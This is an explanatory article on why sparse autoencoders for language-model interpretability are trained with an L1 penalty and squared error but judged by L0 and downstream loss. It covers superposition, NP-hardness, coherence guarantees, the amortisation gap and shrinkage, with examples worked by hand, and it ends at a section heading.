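# Why sparse autoencoders are trained on one objective and judged by another: L1, L0 and downstream loss

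## What a sparse autoencoder is trained on and what it is judged by

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activations of a larger one, usually a language model. An activation is the list of numbers that the model computes at a given layer for a given token of text. The SAE approximates it as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set, each multiplied by a coefficient. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs, hope that each direction will correspond to one property the model represents. They usually judge an SAE by how many directions it uses on a typical input and by how much the language model's predictions worsen when the SAE's output replaces the original activation. The classic training objective instead minimises the squared error in the activation plus a penalty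 on the size of the coefficients. Much of the work on SAE design since 2024 has tried to bring training closer to the measures used for evaluation.

### Why researchers decompose activations

Many neurons in language models respond to several unrelated things, which makes a network hard to interpret one neuron at a time. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) studied one explanation, called superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that overlap slightly. A space of n dimensions holds only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. Because the directions overlap, one active feature looks like faint activity in its neighbours. This interference stays low as long as few features are present at once. In the paper's small example, a network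 had to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, it kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in opposed pairs, and at 90% it stored all five as the corners of a pentagon. Elhage, Hume and colleagues thought it very unclear how far such results carry over to real networks.

If language models do store features this way, an activation is a sparse sum of directions drawn from a set with more directions than the space has dimensions, and the analyst has to find that set. Principal component analysis and similar methods return at most as many directions as there are dimensions, so Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) see a need for larger dictionaries in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. They add that the extra width only supplies candidate directions, and that some representations,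 such as days of the week arranged in a circle, may not fit the format of one direction per feature. It therefore helps to distinguish a "latent", which is a unit of the SAE, from a "feature", which is the property of the model that a latent may or may not capture. The method's usefulness does not depend entirely on the hypothesis. In *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) expect a faithful, sparse and interpretable decomposition to be useful even if it misses part of what the model computes.

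### The architecture and the classic loss

Let $x$ be an activation with $n$ entries, and let the SAE have $M$ latents, with $M$ much larger than $n$. The encoder computes the latents' values:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

Here $W_{\text{enc}}$ is a matrix of learned weights with one row per latent, $b_{\text{enc}}$ holds one learned bias per latent, and ReLU is the function that replaces every negative number with zero. The result $z$ has $M$ entries $z_1, \dots, z_M$, none of them negative. A latent is active on an input when its value is above zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation:

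$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{M} z_i\, d_i$$

The columns $d_1, \dots, d_M$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the directions, one for each latent, and together they form the dictionary. The bias $b_{\text{dec}}$ is a constant offset, which some versions also subtract from $x$ before encoding. Dictionary sizes vary widely. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs with roughly 4,000 to 65,000 latents in *SAEBench*, a benchmark suite, while Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained one with 16 million latents on GPT-4 activations in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*.

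The classic loss, which most later papers take from work by Bricken and colleagues in 2023, has two terms:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{M} z_i$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. Researchers call it mean squared error (MSE) even when they don't divide by the number of entries. The second is the L1 penalty. The L1 norm of a vector is the sum of the absolute values of its entries, which here is just the sum of the entries because ReLU leaves no negative values. The sparsity coefficient $\lambda$ sets the weight of this sum relative to the reconstruction error. Gradient descent adjusts the weights and biases to lower the average loss over many activations. Researchers typically compute and shuffle these in advance, after which training no longer requires the language model.

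The formula as written allows the penalty to shrink without making the latents any sparser. Halving every encoder weight and bias while doubling every decoder column leaves the active latents and the output unchanged but halves the penalty, and repeating this drives the penalty towards zero. The usual fix is to hold each column $d_i$ at length one. Another is to multiply each $z_i$ in the penalty by the length of its column, so that rescaling doesn't change the penalty. *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026) still uses this objective, with unit-length columns and a small extra term on the encoder biases.

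### The measures that evaluators report

The standard measure of sparsity is L0, the number of active latents:

$$L_0 = \sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}[z_i > 0]$$

The bracket equals one when the condition holds and zero otherwise. Papers usually report L0 averaged over many inputs. According to Karvonen and colleagues, researchers typically study SAEs with an L0 between 20 and 200, because earlier work found the most interpretable latents in that range. In an SAE with 65,000 latents, an L0 of 200 means that about 0.3% of the dictionary is active at a time.

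Fidelity can mean closeness to the activation itself or closeness to the model's original predictions. For the activation, a common measure is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), which divides the average reconstruction error by the error of a constant guess:

$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert_2^2}$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over inputs, and $\bar{x}$ is the mean activation. A value of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and a value of 1 means the SAE does no better than always outputting the mean. "Explained variance" is one minus this fraction. *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets to Preserve Interpretability* (2025) and *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) use a slightly different definition, with the variance of the error in the numerator.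 Unlike the squared error, this variance ignores any constant offset in the reconstruction.

To measure the effect on predictions, the evaluator runs the language model on ordinary text, swaps $x$ for $\hat{x}$ at the chosen layer, and lets the remaining layers continue from there. Cross-entropy is the average of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, so lower is better. The simplest downstream measure is its rise:

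$$\Delta \mathrm{CE} = \mathrm{CE}_{\text{SAE}} - \mathrm{CE}_{\text{original}}$$

Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) use this as their main measure of fidelity in *Jumping Ahead* and compute it on 2,048 sequences of 1,024 tokens. In *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, Karvonen (2025) calls it the primary evaluation metric for SAEs and points out that training on squared error does not directly optimise it.

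KL divergence compares the model's whole output distribution before and after the swap. If $p(v)$ is the original probability of each possible next token $v$, and $q(v)$ its probability after the swap, then

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\Vert\, q) = \sum_{v} p(v) \log \frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

averaged over positions in the text. Cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the token that happened to follow. It can stay level, or even improve, on a token where the rest of the distribution has changed a good deal. KL divergence is zero only when every probability is the same as before.

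A rise in cross-entropy of 0.2 is hard to interpret without something to compare it with, so many papers report "loss recovered":

$$\text{loss recovered} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{CE}_{\text{SAE}} - \mathrm{CE}_{\text{original}}}{\mathrm{CE}_{\text{zero}} - \mathrm{CE}_{\text{original}}}$$

$\mathrm{CE}_{\text{zero}}$ is the cross-entropy when zeros replace the activation. If a model's cross-entropy rises from 3.0 to 3.2 with the SAE and to 11.0 with zeros (invented figures), the SAE adds 0.2 and zeros add 8.0, so the loss recovered is 97.5%. Gao and colleagues object that zeros raise the loss so much that a weak reconstruction can still score high. Some researchers use the mean activation as the baseline instead, and Shi and colleagues warn against comparing scores across the two baselines. According to *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026), the KL score in SAEBench also uses the zero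 baseline.

### The sparsity-fidelity curve

Neither L0 nor reconstruction error means much alone, because an SAE can reach a low L0 by reconstructing badly and a low error by activating many latents. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which still includes the ReLU and L1 recipe among the designs it compares, reports that a change to another design lowered the FVU on GPT-2 activations from 0.157 to 0.146 but raised L0 from 56.8 to 59.9. Those four figures don't show how much of the gain came from better latents and how much from using more of them.

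Researchers therefore compare training methods by plotting a curve for each. They fix the architecture and dictionary size, train several SAEs that differ only in $\lambda$, and plot each SAE's fidelity against its L0. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (Minegishi, Furuta et al., 2025) shows the usual pattern on GPT-2 small, where L0 falls and the error rises as $\lambda$ grows. One training method beats another when it has better fidelity at every L0. The dictionary size has to stay fixed because a wider dictionary makes it easier to reach a low error at the same L0. *Aligned Training* (2026), for instance, trains ReLU SAEs at four values of $\lambda$ for each of three dictionary sizes, and compares them at matched L0 on explained variance and recovered cross-entropy.

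Matching L0 takes some work because $\lambda$ controls it only indirectly, so the experimenter has to train an SAE to find out its L0. To compare methods at an L0 of exactly 128, Gao and colleagues had to interpolate between trained SAEs. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) uses a controller that adjusts $\lambda$ during training until the SAE reaches a target L0. Fidelity also does not always improve steadily with L0. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found some curves where it did not when they compared Gated and ordinary SAEs, and they attributed this to difficulties in training. Karvonen and colleagues recommend covering L0 values from 20 to 200, since many other scores also change with sparsity. They consider a good curve of fidelity against L0 necessary but not sufficient evidence of a good SAE.

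### One input worked by hand

Take an activation with two entries, $x = (2.5,\ 2.0)$, and an SAE with three latents, whose directions are $d_1 = (1,\ 0)$, $d_2 = (0,\ 1)$ and $d_3 = (0.6,\ 0.8)$. Each has length one, and the decoder bias is zero. Suppose the encoder's sums come to 1.0, −0.4 and 2.0. ReLU turns the negative one into zero, which leaves the latent values $z = (1,\ 0,\ 2)$. Their L1 is 1 + 0 + 2 = 3, and their L0 is 2. The reconstruction is

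$$\hat{x} = 1 \cdot (1,\ 0) + 2 \cdot (0.6,\ 0.8) = (2.2,\ 1.6)$$

which misses the activation by (0.3, 0.4), a squared error of 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25. With $\lambda = 0.1$ the classic loss is 0.25 + 0.3 = 0.55.

Raising the third latent to 2.5 makes the reconstruction exact, leaves L0 at 2 and increases L1 to 3.5. The new values are better when judged by L0 and fidelity. They also have the lower classic loss when $\lambda = 0.1$, at 0.35. But when $\lambda = 1$, the loss is 3.5 for the exact reconstruction and 3.25 for the inexact one, although both use the same two latents. This downward pull on the values of active latents is called shrinkage.

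One code can also be sparser than another by L0 but not by L1. The third direction alone, at a value of 3.1, reconstructs the activation with a squared error of 0.64. This code uses one latent instead of the first code's two, but its L1 is higher, at 3.1 compared with 3.0. Measuring the downstream loss requires running the language model with the reconstruction in place, because the loss can't be calculated from these vectors alone.

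Gradient descent can use the L1 penalty because it is differentiable wherever a latent is active, with a slope of $\lambda$ at any positive value. But L1 measures the total magnitude of the latents, while evaluators want a count of the active ones. L0 is that count, but its gradient is zero wherever a latent is active, so gradient descent can't use it. For example, lowering the third latent from 2.0 to 1.9 leaves the count at two. Squared error and downstream loss both have usable gradients, but they measure different things and need different amounts of computation.

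| Quantity | Does it measure what evaluators want? | Does it give a useful gradient? | What does it cost per training step? |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | No. It adds up the latents' values, and evaluators want the number of active latents. | Yes, for every active latent. | Almost nothing: one sum over values the SAE has already computed. |
| L0 | Yes, as the standard measure of sparsity. | No. It is zero almost everywhere. | Almost nothing: one count over the same values. |
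| MSE | In part. It measures closeness to the activation and ignores the effect on predictions. | Yes. | Little: one pass forward and back through the SAE, on stored activations. |
| Downstream loss | Yes, as the standard measure of fidelity to the model's predictions. | Yes, by way of the language model's later layers. | Much more: extra forward and backward passes through the language model. |

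## Why the number of active latents cannot be minimised by gradient descent

In *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L_0 Regularization* (2017), Louizos, Welling and Kingma wanted to minimise the number of non-zero weights in a network, which is mathematically the same problem as minimising the number of active latents in an SAE. They call the problem intractable because the count is non-differentiable and because the number of on-off combinations grows exponentially with the number of weights. In *Sparsifying Parametric Models with L_0 Regularization* (2024), a tutorial on their method, Botteghi and Fasel go further and say that the search is combinatorial because the count has no derivative.

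Minimising the number of active latents (L0) poses three separate difficulties. The count provides no useful gradient, and the sparsest code (the list of latent values for one input) is hard to find even with methods that need no gradient. An SAE also has to produce its code in one pass, without searching. Replacing L0 with L1 provides a useful gradient and makes the search tractable, although the result is the sparsest code only under certain conditions. It doesn't help the SAE produce that code in one pass.

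### A penalty with no slope

A small change to an active latent leaves L0 unchanged. If adjusting a weight lowers a latent from 0.3 to 0.29, L0 counts it as 1 both before and after, so the slope is (1 − 1)/0.01 = 0. L0 changes only when the latent reaches zero, where it drops by one and has no derivative, and an encoder sum is almost never exactly zero.

Gradient descent multiplies this slope by the other terms of the chain rule. For the encoder weights $w_i$ of latent $i$, with encoder sum $a_i = w_i \cdot x + b_i$, the L0 penalty contributes

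$$\frac{\partial}{\partial w_i}\,\lambda\,\mathbf{1}[a_i > 0] = \lambda \cdot 0 \cdot x = 0$$

A ReLU SAE trained on squared error plus $\lambda L_0$ therefore receives exactly the same updates as one trained on squared error alone, whether $\lambda$ is 0.001 or a million. Rajamanoharan and colleagues make the same point about their own design, in which each latent has a learned threshold: the L0 penalty gives no gradient to the threshold or to any other parameter. (The loss averaged over the whole distribution of inputs does have a useful slope, which their training method estimates.)

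The simplest case has an exact solution that gradient descent misses. Suppose the activation is a single number $x$, and one latent with value $f$ has to reconstruct it. The loss is

$$(x - f)^2 + \lambda\,\mathbf{1}[f \neq 0]$$

Every non-zero $f$ adds the same penalty $\lambda$, so the best non-zero choice is $f = x$, which gives a total loss of $\lambda$. Choosing $f = 0$ gives a loss of $x^2$. The best $f$ is therefore $x$ if $x^2$ exceeds $\lambda$ and zero otherwise, a rule that statisticians call hard thresholding. With $\lambda = 0.25$, an $x$ of 0.6 stays at 0.6 because $x^2 = 0.36$ is above $\lambda$, while an $x$ of 0.4 becomes zero because $x^2 = 0.16$ is below it. Values above the threshold keep their full size, which is why Louizos and colleagues say that L0 causes no shrinkage. L1 instead subtracts a fixed amount from every value it keeps.

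If $x = 0.4$ and gradient descent starts at any positive $f$, the only slope comes from the squared error, which moves $f$ to 0.4, where the loss is 0.25. The loss would be only 0.16 at $f = 0$, but gradient descent doesn't get there because the slope pushes $f$ back up whenever it is between 0 and 0.4.

Hard thresholding also solves the problem for a whole dictionary if its directions are all perpendicular. The squared error then splits into a separate term for each latent, so one comparison per latent is enough to decide which to keep. The missing gradient alone therefore doesn't make L0 hard to minimise. But SAE dictionaries have far too many directions for all of them to be perpendicular.

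### Choosing the best set of latents

When directions overlap, the best value for one latent depends on which others are active. Once someone has fixed the set of active latents, finding their values is a routine least-squares problem. The trouble is the number of sets. There are

$$\binom{16384}{20} \approx 8 \times 10^{65}$$

ways to choose 20 latents from 16,384. A computer that checked a billion billion sets per second would need more than $10^{40}$ years to go through them for a single activation.

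A cleverer method might avoid checking every set, but probably no method is fast on every input. Natarajan (1995) proved in *Sparse Approximate Solutions to Linear-Systems* that it is NP-hard to find the vector with the fewest non-zero entries that reproduces a target to within a given error. A polynomial-time method for this task would also give polynomial-time methods for a large class of other problems for which nobody has found one.

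According to *Variable Selection is Hard* (Foster, Karloff and Thaler, 2014), Natarajan started from a puzzle called exact cover, which gives a list of three-element sets and asks whether some of them cover every element exactly once. In the sparse coding version, each set becomes a direction with ones at its three elements and zeros elsewhere, and the target is a vector of ones. With 300 elements, a code that reproduces the target exactly needs at least 100 directions, because each direction has only three nonzero entries. It can use exactly 100 only if the chosen sets don't overlap, so finding the sparsest code would solve the puzzle.

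The problem remains hard in the worst case even when an approximate answer is enough. Foster and colleagues showed that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no polynomial-time algorithm can always come close to the target, even if it may use many more directions than the sparsest exact solution.

Finding the sparsest code is hard in the worst case, but some methods often work. Jokar and Pfetsch, in *Exact and Approximate Sparse Solutions of Underdetermined Linear Equations*, computed exact answers for small instances with branch-and-cut, a search technique that rules out many candidates without checking each one. For larger instances, a common choice is orthogonal matching pursuit, a greedy method that starts with no active directions, adds the one that most reduces the remaining error, refits all the values and repeats. It never uses a derivative of L0. According to Bruckstein,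 Donoho and Elad's 2009 review, *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals*, the number of operations is proportional to the product of the number of directions chosen, the number available and the number of dimensions. Choosing 20 directions from 16,384 in 768 dimensions then takes on the order of 250 million operations. The method can also fail badly. The review cites cases in which a code with a few directions exists, but the greedy search returns one with as many directions as dimensions.

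This assumes the dictionary is already known, but an SAE has to learn it too. *On the Computational Intractability of Exact and Approximate Dictionary Learning* (2014) proves that finding the dictionary with the sparsest codes is also NP-hard, even when the dictionary has only as many directions as the space has dimensions.

### Encoding in one pass

SAEs developed out of an older method, sparse coding, which solves an optimisation problem afresh for every input. With a dictionary $D$, whose columns are the directions, it looks for

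$$\min_{z}\ \lVert x - Dz \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

An SAE instead trains an encoder to map an activation to its code with one matrix multiplication and a ReLU. Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues (2026), in *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, say this makes the approach practical for large collections of activations and very wide dictionaries. The encoder's code can be worse than the one a search would find, and researchers call the difference the amortisation gap.

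The three-latent dictionary from the previous section shows how the gap arises. Its third direction is $d_3 = 0.6\,d_1 + 0.8\,d_2$. Ideally, the third latent would be active when the activation is a multiple of $d_3$ and inactive when it is a positive multiple of $d_1$ or $d_2$ alone. To stay inactive on every positive multiple of $d_1$ and $d_2$, the latent can't have a positive weight on either direction or a positive bias. But then its encoder sum is never positive on multiples of $d_3$ either. A search avoids this problem by comparing whole codes and finding that one direction reconstructs the activation exactly.

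O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, proved a general version of this result. They considered codes with at most $K$ non-zero entries, where $K$ is two or more, projected into a space with fewer dimensions than the code has entries. Even when the space has enough dimensions for an ideal method to recover the codes, an encoder made of one linear map and a simple nonlinearity can't recover all of them. The encoder sums are a linear function of the activation, so they can vary in only as many dimensions as the activation has. The theorem covers every possible sparse code and doesn't measure the gap between such an encoder and the ideal method on the inputs a language model produces.

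To measure the gap, O'Neill and colleagues generated data from 16 known features, three active at a time, in eight dimensions. They scored each method by the correlation between the true and recovered values. When they supplied the true dictionary, an encoder with a hidden layer scored nearly 10% higher than the standard SAE encoder. The highest score came from starting with the SAE's code and optimising it separately for each input. When the methods also had to learn the dictionary, sparse coding scored more than 10% higher than the others.

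O'Neill and colleagues also trained dictionaries of 16,896 latents on 768-dimensional activations from GPT-2 small. The standard SAE had a normalised squared error of 0.061 at an L0 of 35.7. The encoder with a hidden layer did better on both measures, with an error of 0.055 at an L0 of 31.1, but 22% of its latents were dead, compared with 11% for the SAE. Each method learned its own dictionary, so some of the gain may come from better directions rather than better encoding. Sparse coding reached an L0 of about 18.6 after they discarded tiny values, but its error was higher, at 0.070. They had not tuned it for this scale, and one point per method can't establish which has the better tradeoff between sparsity and fidelity.

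Some researchers prefer a simple encoder, even though it leaves the gap open, because a more powerful one might extract information that the language model never uses. O'Neill and colleagues think this is too restrictive, since the activations already result from many layers of computation. They had a language model write an explanation of each latent, then scored from 0 to 1 how well the explanation predicted where the latent was active. The median score was 0.83 for the encoder with a hidden layer and about 0.6 for both the SAE and sparse coding. This is evidence against the claim that stronger encoders must give less interpretable latents, but it doesn't show that the language model uses what those latents represent. The experiments also left out newer SAE designs. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) still describes the gap as a limitation of standard SAEs.

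### Why L1 was the natural substitute

Because L1 has a usable gradient, each training step pushes down every active latent, and some of them reach zero. L1 also makes it much easier to find a code when the dictionary is fixed, because the squared error plus an L1 penalty is a convex function of the code. Every local minimum of a convex function is a global minimum, so a method that takes small downhill steps can't get stuck at a poor solution. With an L0 penalty, each set of latents can have its own local minimum, and the gradient doesn't show whether another set would be better.

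L1 is also the convex penalty closest to L0. A latent with values between 0 and 1 adds 0 to L0 when it is zero and 1 otherwise. The highest convex function that never exceeds this is the straight line from 0 to 1, which is L1. Bruckstein and colleagues also reach L1 by summing $|z_i|^p$ over the latents. As $p$ approaches zero, the sum approaches L0, but the penalty is not convex for any $p$ below one. At $p = 1$ it is convex, and standard methods such as linear programming can find the exact code with the lowest L1. Replacing L0 with L1 in this way is called a convex relaxation.

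SAE training as a whole isn't convex, because it learns the encoder and the dictionary together. The guarantees in the next part apply only to searching for codes with a fixed dictionary.

### When L1 finds the sparsest code

The code with the lowest L1 is not always the one with the fewest active latents. Take the activation $(0,\ 3.84,\ 0)$ and five directions of length one:

$$d_1 = (0.8,\ 0.6,\ 0), \quad d_2 = (-0.8,\ 0.6,\ 0), \quad d_3 = (0,\ 0.8,\ 0.6)$$
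$$d_4 = (0.48,\ 0.8,\ -0.36), \quad d_5 = (-0.48,\ 0.8,\ -0.36)$$

The first two directions reconstruct the activation exactly with a value of 3.2 each, which gives an L0 of 2 and an L1 of 6.4. The other three also reconstruct it exactly, with values of 1.8, 1.5 and 1.5, which gives an L0 of 3 but an L1 of only 4.8. Minimising L1 therefore selects the three-latent code. The first two directions need large values because they partly cancel each other, and only L1 penalises large values.

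Whether this can happen depends on how much the directions overlap. Let every direction have length one, and let $\mu$, the coherence of the dictionary, be the largest overlap between any two of them:

$$\mu = \max_{i \neq j} |d_i \cdot d_j|$$

Suppose an activation has an exact code with

$$L_0 < \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\mu}\right)$$

Then that code is both the sparsest exact code and the one with the lowest L1. Bruckstein and colleagues trace this result partly to Donoho and Elad's *Optimally sparse representation in general (nonorthogonal) dictionaries via ℓ1 minimization* (2003), and show that the same condition guarantees that orthogonal matching pursuit succeeds. In the five-direction example, $\mu$ is 0.864, so the condition covers only codes with one active latent.

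To prove this, suppose a second code also reconstructs the activation, and let $e_i$ be the difference between the two codes at latent $i$. Because both codes give the same reconstruction, $\sum_j e_j d_j = 0$. Taking the overlap of this sum with $d_i$ shows that $|e_i|$ is at most $\mu$ times the total size of the other differences, so no latent can account for more than a fraction $\mu/(1+\mu)$ of the total change. The second code can lower L1 only by reducing latents that were active in the first, since any change to an inactive latent adds to L1. Those reductions must make up at least half of the total change, or L1 will rise. But $k$ active latents can account for at most $k\mu/(1+\mu)$ of it, which is less than half whenever $k$ is below $(1 + 1/\mu)/2$, so in that case the second code has a higher L1.

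A wide dictionary can't keep all its overlaps small. For $M$ directions in $n$ dimensions, the Welch bound gives the lowest possible coherence:

$$\mu \geq \sqrt{\frac{M - n}{n(M - 1)}}$$

With 46,080 directions in 768 dimensions, $\mu$ is at least 0.036, so the guarantee covers at most 14 active latents, fewer than the 20 to 200 that researchers typically use. The limit is also 14 for the narrower GPT-2 dictionaries that O'Neill and colleagues trained, because the bound depends mostly on the number of dimensions once the dictionary is several times wider than the space. The limit rises slowly as dimensions are added. Wieciech and colleagues compare SAEs with 32,768 latents in 2,048 dimensions at an L0 of 64, where the guarantee would cover at most 23. These figures assume that the directions are spread out as evenly as possible, and a single pair with an overlap of 0.5 reduces the limit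 to one active latent.

The limit of 14 is guaranteed for every possible set of active latents, and L1 usually does much better on random examples. Bruckstein and colleagues tested it on a random dictionary of 200 directions in 100 dimensions, whose coherence of 0.424 guaranteed success for only one active entry. In 100 trials at each sparsity level, both L1 minimisation and orthogonal matching pursuit recovered the sparsest code at every level up to 26 active entries. The coherence condition requires the number of dimensions to grow roughly with the square of the number of active latents $K$. For random dictionaries, O'Neill and colleagues cite a weaker requirement, which grows only in proportion to $K \log(M/K)$. It comes from compressed sensing, the study of how to recover sparse signals from few measurements.

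These less restrictive results depend on randomness. Çivril (2017), in *Sparse Approximation is Provably Hard under Coherent Dictionaries*, gives reasons to think that no efficient algorithm can guarantee much more than the coherence condition does for arbitrary dictionaries. A learned dictionary is not random, and related features may well have similar directions and be active together, both of which the hardest cases require.

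The guarantee also assumes that a sparse code reconstructs the activation exactly, but SAEs always leave some error. Donoho, Elad and Temlyakov (2006), in *Stable Recovery of Sparse Overcomplete Representations in the Presence of Noise*, showed that recovery can still be stable if the code is sparse enough and the dictionary has a favourable structure. Bruckstein and colleagues give a version for L1 with a limit half as high, or seven active latents for the dictionary of 46,080. It guarantees that the recovered values are close to the true ones, but not that the same latents are active.

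## What the L1 penalty does in place of counting

Even when the L1 penalty leads to the right set of active latents, it makes all their values too small, and this shrinkage doesn't reduce the number of active latents. L1 also influences which directions the SAE learns, and correcting the latents' values after training doesn't reverse that.

### How much an active latent loses

Take again an activation that is a single number $x$, which one latent with value $f$ has to reconstruct. With an L1 penalty the loss is

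$$(x - f)^2 + \lambda f, \qquad f \geq 0$$

Its slope is $-2(x - f) + \lambda$, which is zero at

$$f = x - \frac{\lambda}{2}$$

If $x$ is below $\lambda/2$, the formula gives a negative number, so the best allowed value is zero. Statisticians call this rule soft thresholding. Rajamanoharan and colleagues illustrate it with $x = 1$ and $\lambda = 1$, where the latent takes the value 1/2 although a value of 1 would reconstruct the activation exactly. The loss is 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75 when the latent is 1/2, and 0 + 1 = 1 when it is 1. L0 is 1 in both cases, so the reconstruction is worse but no sparser.

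The L1 penalty lowers every latent that stays active by the same amount, so weak latents lose a larger share of their value. With $\lambda = 1$, a latent that should be at 10 drops to 9.5 (5%), while one that should be at 0.6 drops to 0.1 (more than 80%).

Soft thresholding can also leave latents barely active, because an $x$ just above $\lambda/2$ gives an $f$ just above zero. Hard thresholding, the corresponding rule for L0, never gives a value between zero and $\sqrt{\lambda}$. A latent at 0.01 adds almost nothing to the L1 penalty or the reconstruction, but it adds 1 to L0. In *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, the conference version of their 2024 paper, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues note that SAEs trained with L1 tend to have many such weak latents. They think it plausible that pruning these latents after training, with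 little compute, would close part of the gap between these SAEs and their own design.

When several latents are active, the loss in value also depends on how their directions overlap. Suppose two latents have directions of length one with overlap $\rho = d_1 \cdot d_2$, and together they reconstruct an activation exactly. Lowering both by $\delta$ saves $2\lambda\delta$ in penalty and adds a squared error of $2(1 + \rho)\delta^2$. The best choice is

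$$\delta = \frac{\lambda}{2(1 + \rho)}$$

Perpendicular latents lose $\lambda/2$ each, as before. When $\rho$ is negative, the latents' directions partly cancel, so lowering both changes the reconstruction less and each latent loses more.

### Why a lower L1 need not mean fewer latents

Suppose two latents with perpendicular directions reconstruct an activation exactly at values of 10 and 1. Lowering the first from 10 to 9 reduces L1 by 1 and adds 1 to the squared error. Switching off the second has the same effects, so the classic loss is the same after either change, whatever the value of $\lambda$, even though only switching off the second makes the code sparser.

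The five-direction example in the previous section showed that L1 and L0 can rank two exact codes in opposite orders. In such cases the sparser code can also suffer more from shrinkage. Take the activation $x = (1,\ 1,\ 1)$. The three axis directions reconstruct it with a value of 1 each, for an L0 of 3 and an L1 of 3. Apart from rounding, these two directions of length one also reconstruct it, with a value of 3 each:

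$$(0.844,\ -0.510,\ 0.167) \quad \text{and} \quad (-0.510,\ 0.844,\ 0.167)$$

This code has an L0 of 2 but an L1 of 6. Its two directions have an overlap of about −0.83, so by the formula above each latent's activation shrinks by $3\lambda$, six times as much as in the axis code. L1 therefore favours codes whose directions are perpendicular or point roughly the same way over codes whose directions oppose one another, even when the latter use fewer latents.

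In trained SAEs, L1 and L0 usually fall together as $\lambda$ rises, but not in proportion. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), informal research notes from its interpretability team, give figures for SAEs trained on a four-layer language model. At one site, raising $\lambda$ from 2 to 10 cut L0 by a factor of ten, from 264 to 26, but cut L1 only from 95 to 39. The team had also seen cases in which halving the number of latents and training for twice as long lowered L0 by 30% but changed L1 and the squared error, the two terms of the training loss, by less than 1%.

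### Why the length of the directions matters

Unlike L0, the L1 penalty depends on the scale of the latents, so an SAE can lower it without becoming any sparser by scaling its encoder down and its decoder up.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues prevent this by fixing the length of every decoder column at one. The alternative, which weights each latent by the length of its column, leaves the lengths free and uses the penalty

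$$\lambda \sum_{i=1}^{M} z_i\, \lVert d_i \rVert_2$$

Anthropic adopted this version in April 2024 and considered it the most important change to its training method since the 2023 work, though the team had not tested every change separately.

The weighted penalty may make training easier, but it has the same best solutions as the fixed-length version. After training, multiplying each latent's encoder weights and bias by $\lVert d_i \rVert$ and dividing its decoder column by the same number gives an SAE with unit-length decoder columns, the same outputs and the same loss. Anthropic rescales its SAEs this way to simplify its analysis. Because the two versions are equivalent, the weighted penalty causes as much shrinkage, and the April notes still list shrinkage as something to improve.

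The effect of a fixed $\lambda$ also depends on the scale of the activations. If every activation doubles and the SAE's relative error stays the same, the squared error quadruples but L1 only doubles, so the L1 penalty has less weight relative to the error. The forum post *Normalizing Sparse Autoencoders* reports that when SAEs were trained on several layers of a language model at once, both L1 and L0 differed greatly between layers. It attributes this to differences in activation size and expects shrinkage to be worse where activations are large. The derivation above suggests the opposite, because $\lambda/2$ is a smaller share of a large value than of a small one. Anthropic multiplies each dataset by a constant so that the average length of an activation is $\sqrt{n}$, which gives $\lambda$ a similar meaning across models of different sizes.

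### L1 as an assumption about latent values

The classic loss also has a statistical reading. Suppose that each activation is a sum of dictionary directions plus Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma^2$ in each entry, and that before seeing the activation we expect each latent's value to follow the density

$$p(z_i) \propto e^{-\nu z_i}, \qquad z_i \geq 0$$

The most probable code given the activation then minimises the squared error plus $\lambda \sum_i z_i$, with $\lambda = 2\sigma^2\nu$. In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) derive the assumptions behind several SAE designs this way. They describe the L1 assumption as a Laplace distribution, which is the same density extended symmetrically to negative values. They find that an L0 penalty assumes all values of an active latent are equally likely up to some maximum.

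On this reading, shrinkage follows from the assumption that small values are more common than large ones. When noise leaves some doubt about a latent's value, the estimate moves towards zero. This correction is reasonable if the true values follow the assumed distribution, but it biases every estimate of a feature downwards if that feature is usually either absent or strongly present.

The assumption is also an odd description of sparse data, because a value drawn from this density is almost never exactly zero, so a code drawn from it would have every latent active. Zeros appear only because the SAE looks for the single most probable code, in which weak latents are exactly zero. Lubana and colleagues mainly question a different assumption, shared by L1 and the other designs they examine, that a latent's value at one token is independent of its values at earlier tokens. They show that language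 model activations depend strongly on what came before.

### Shrinkage in trained SAEs

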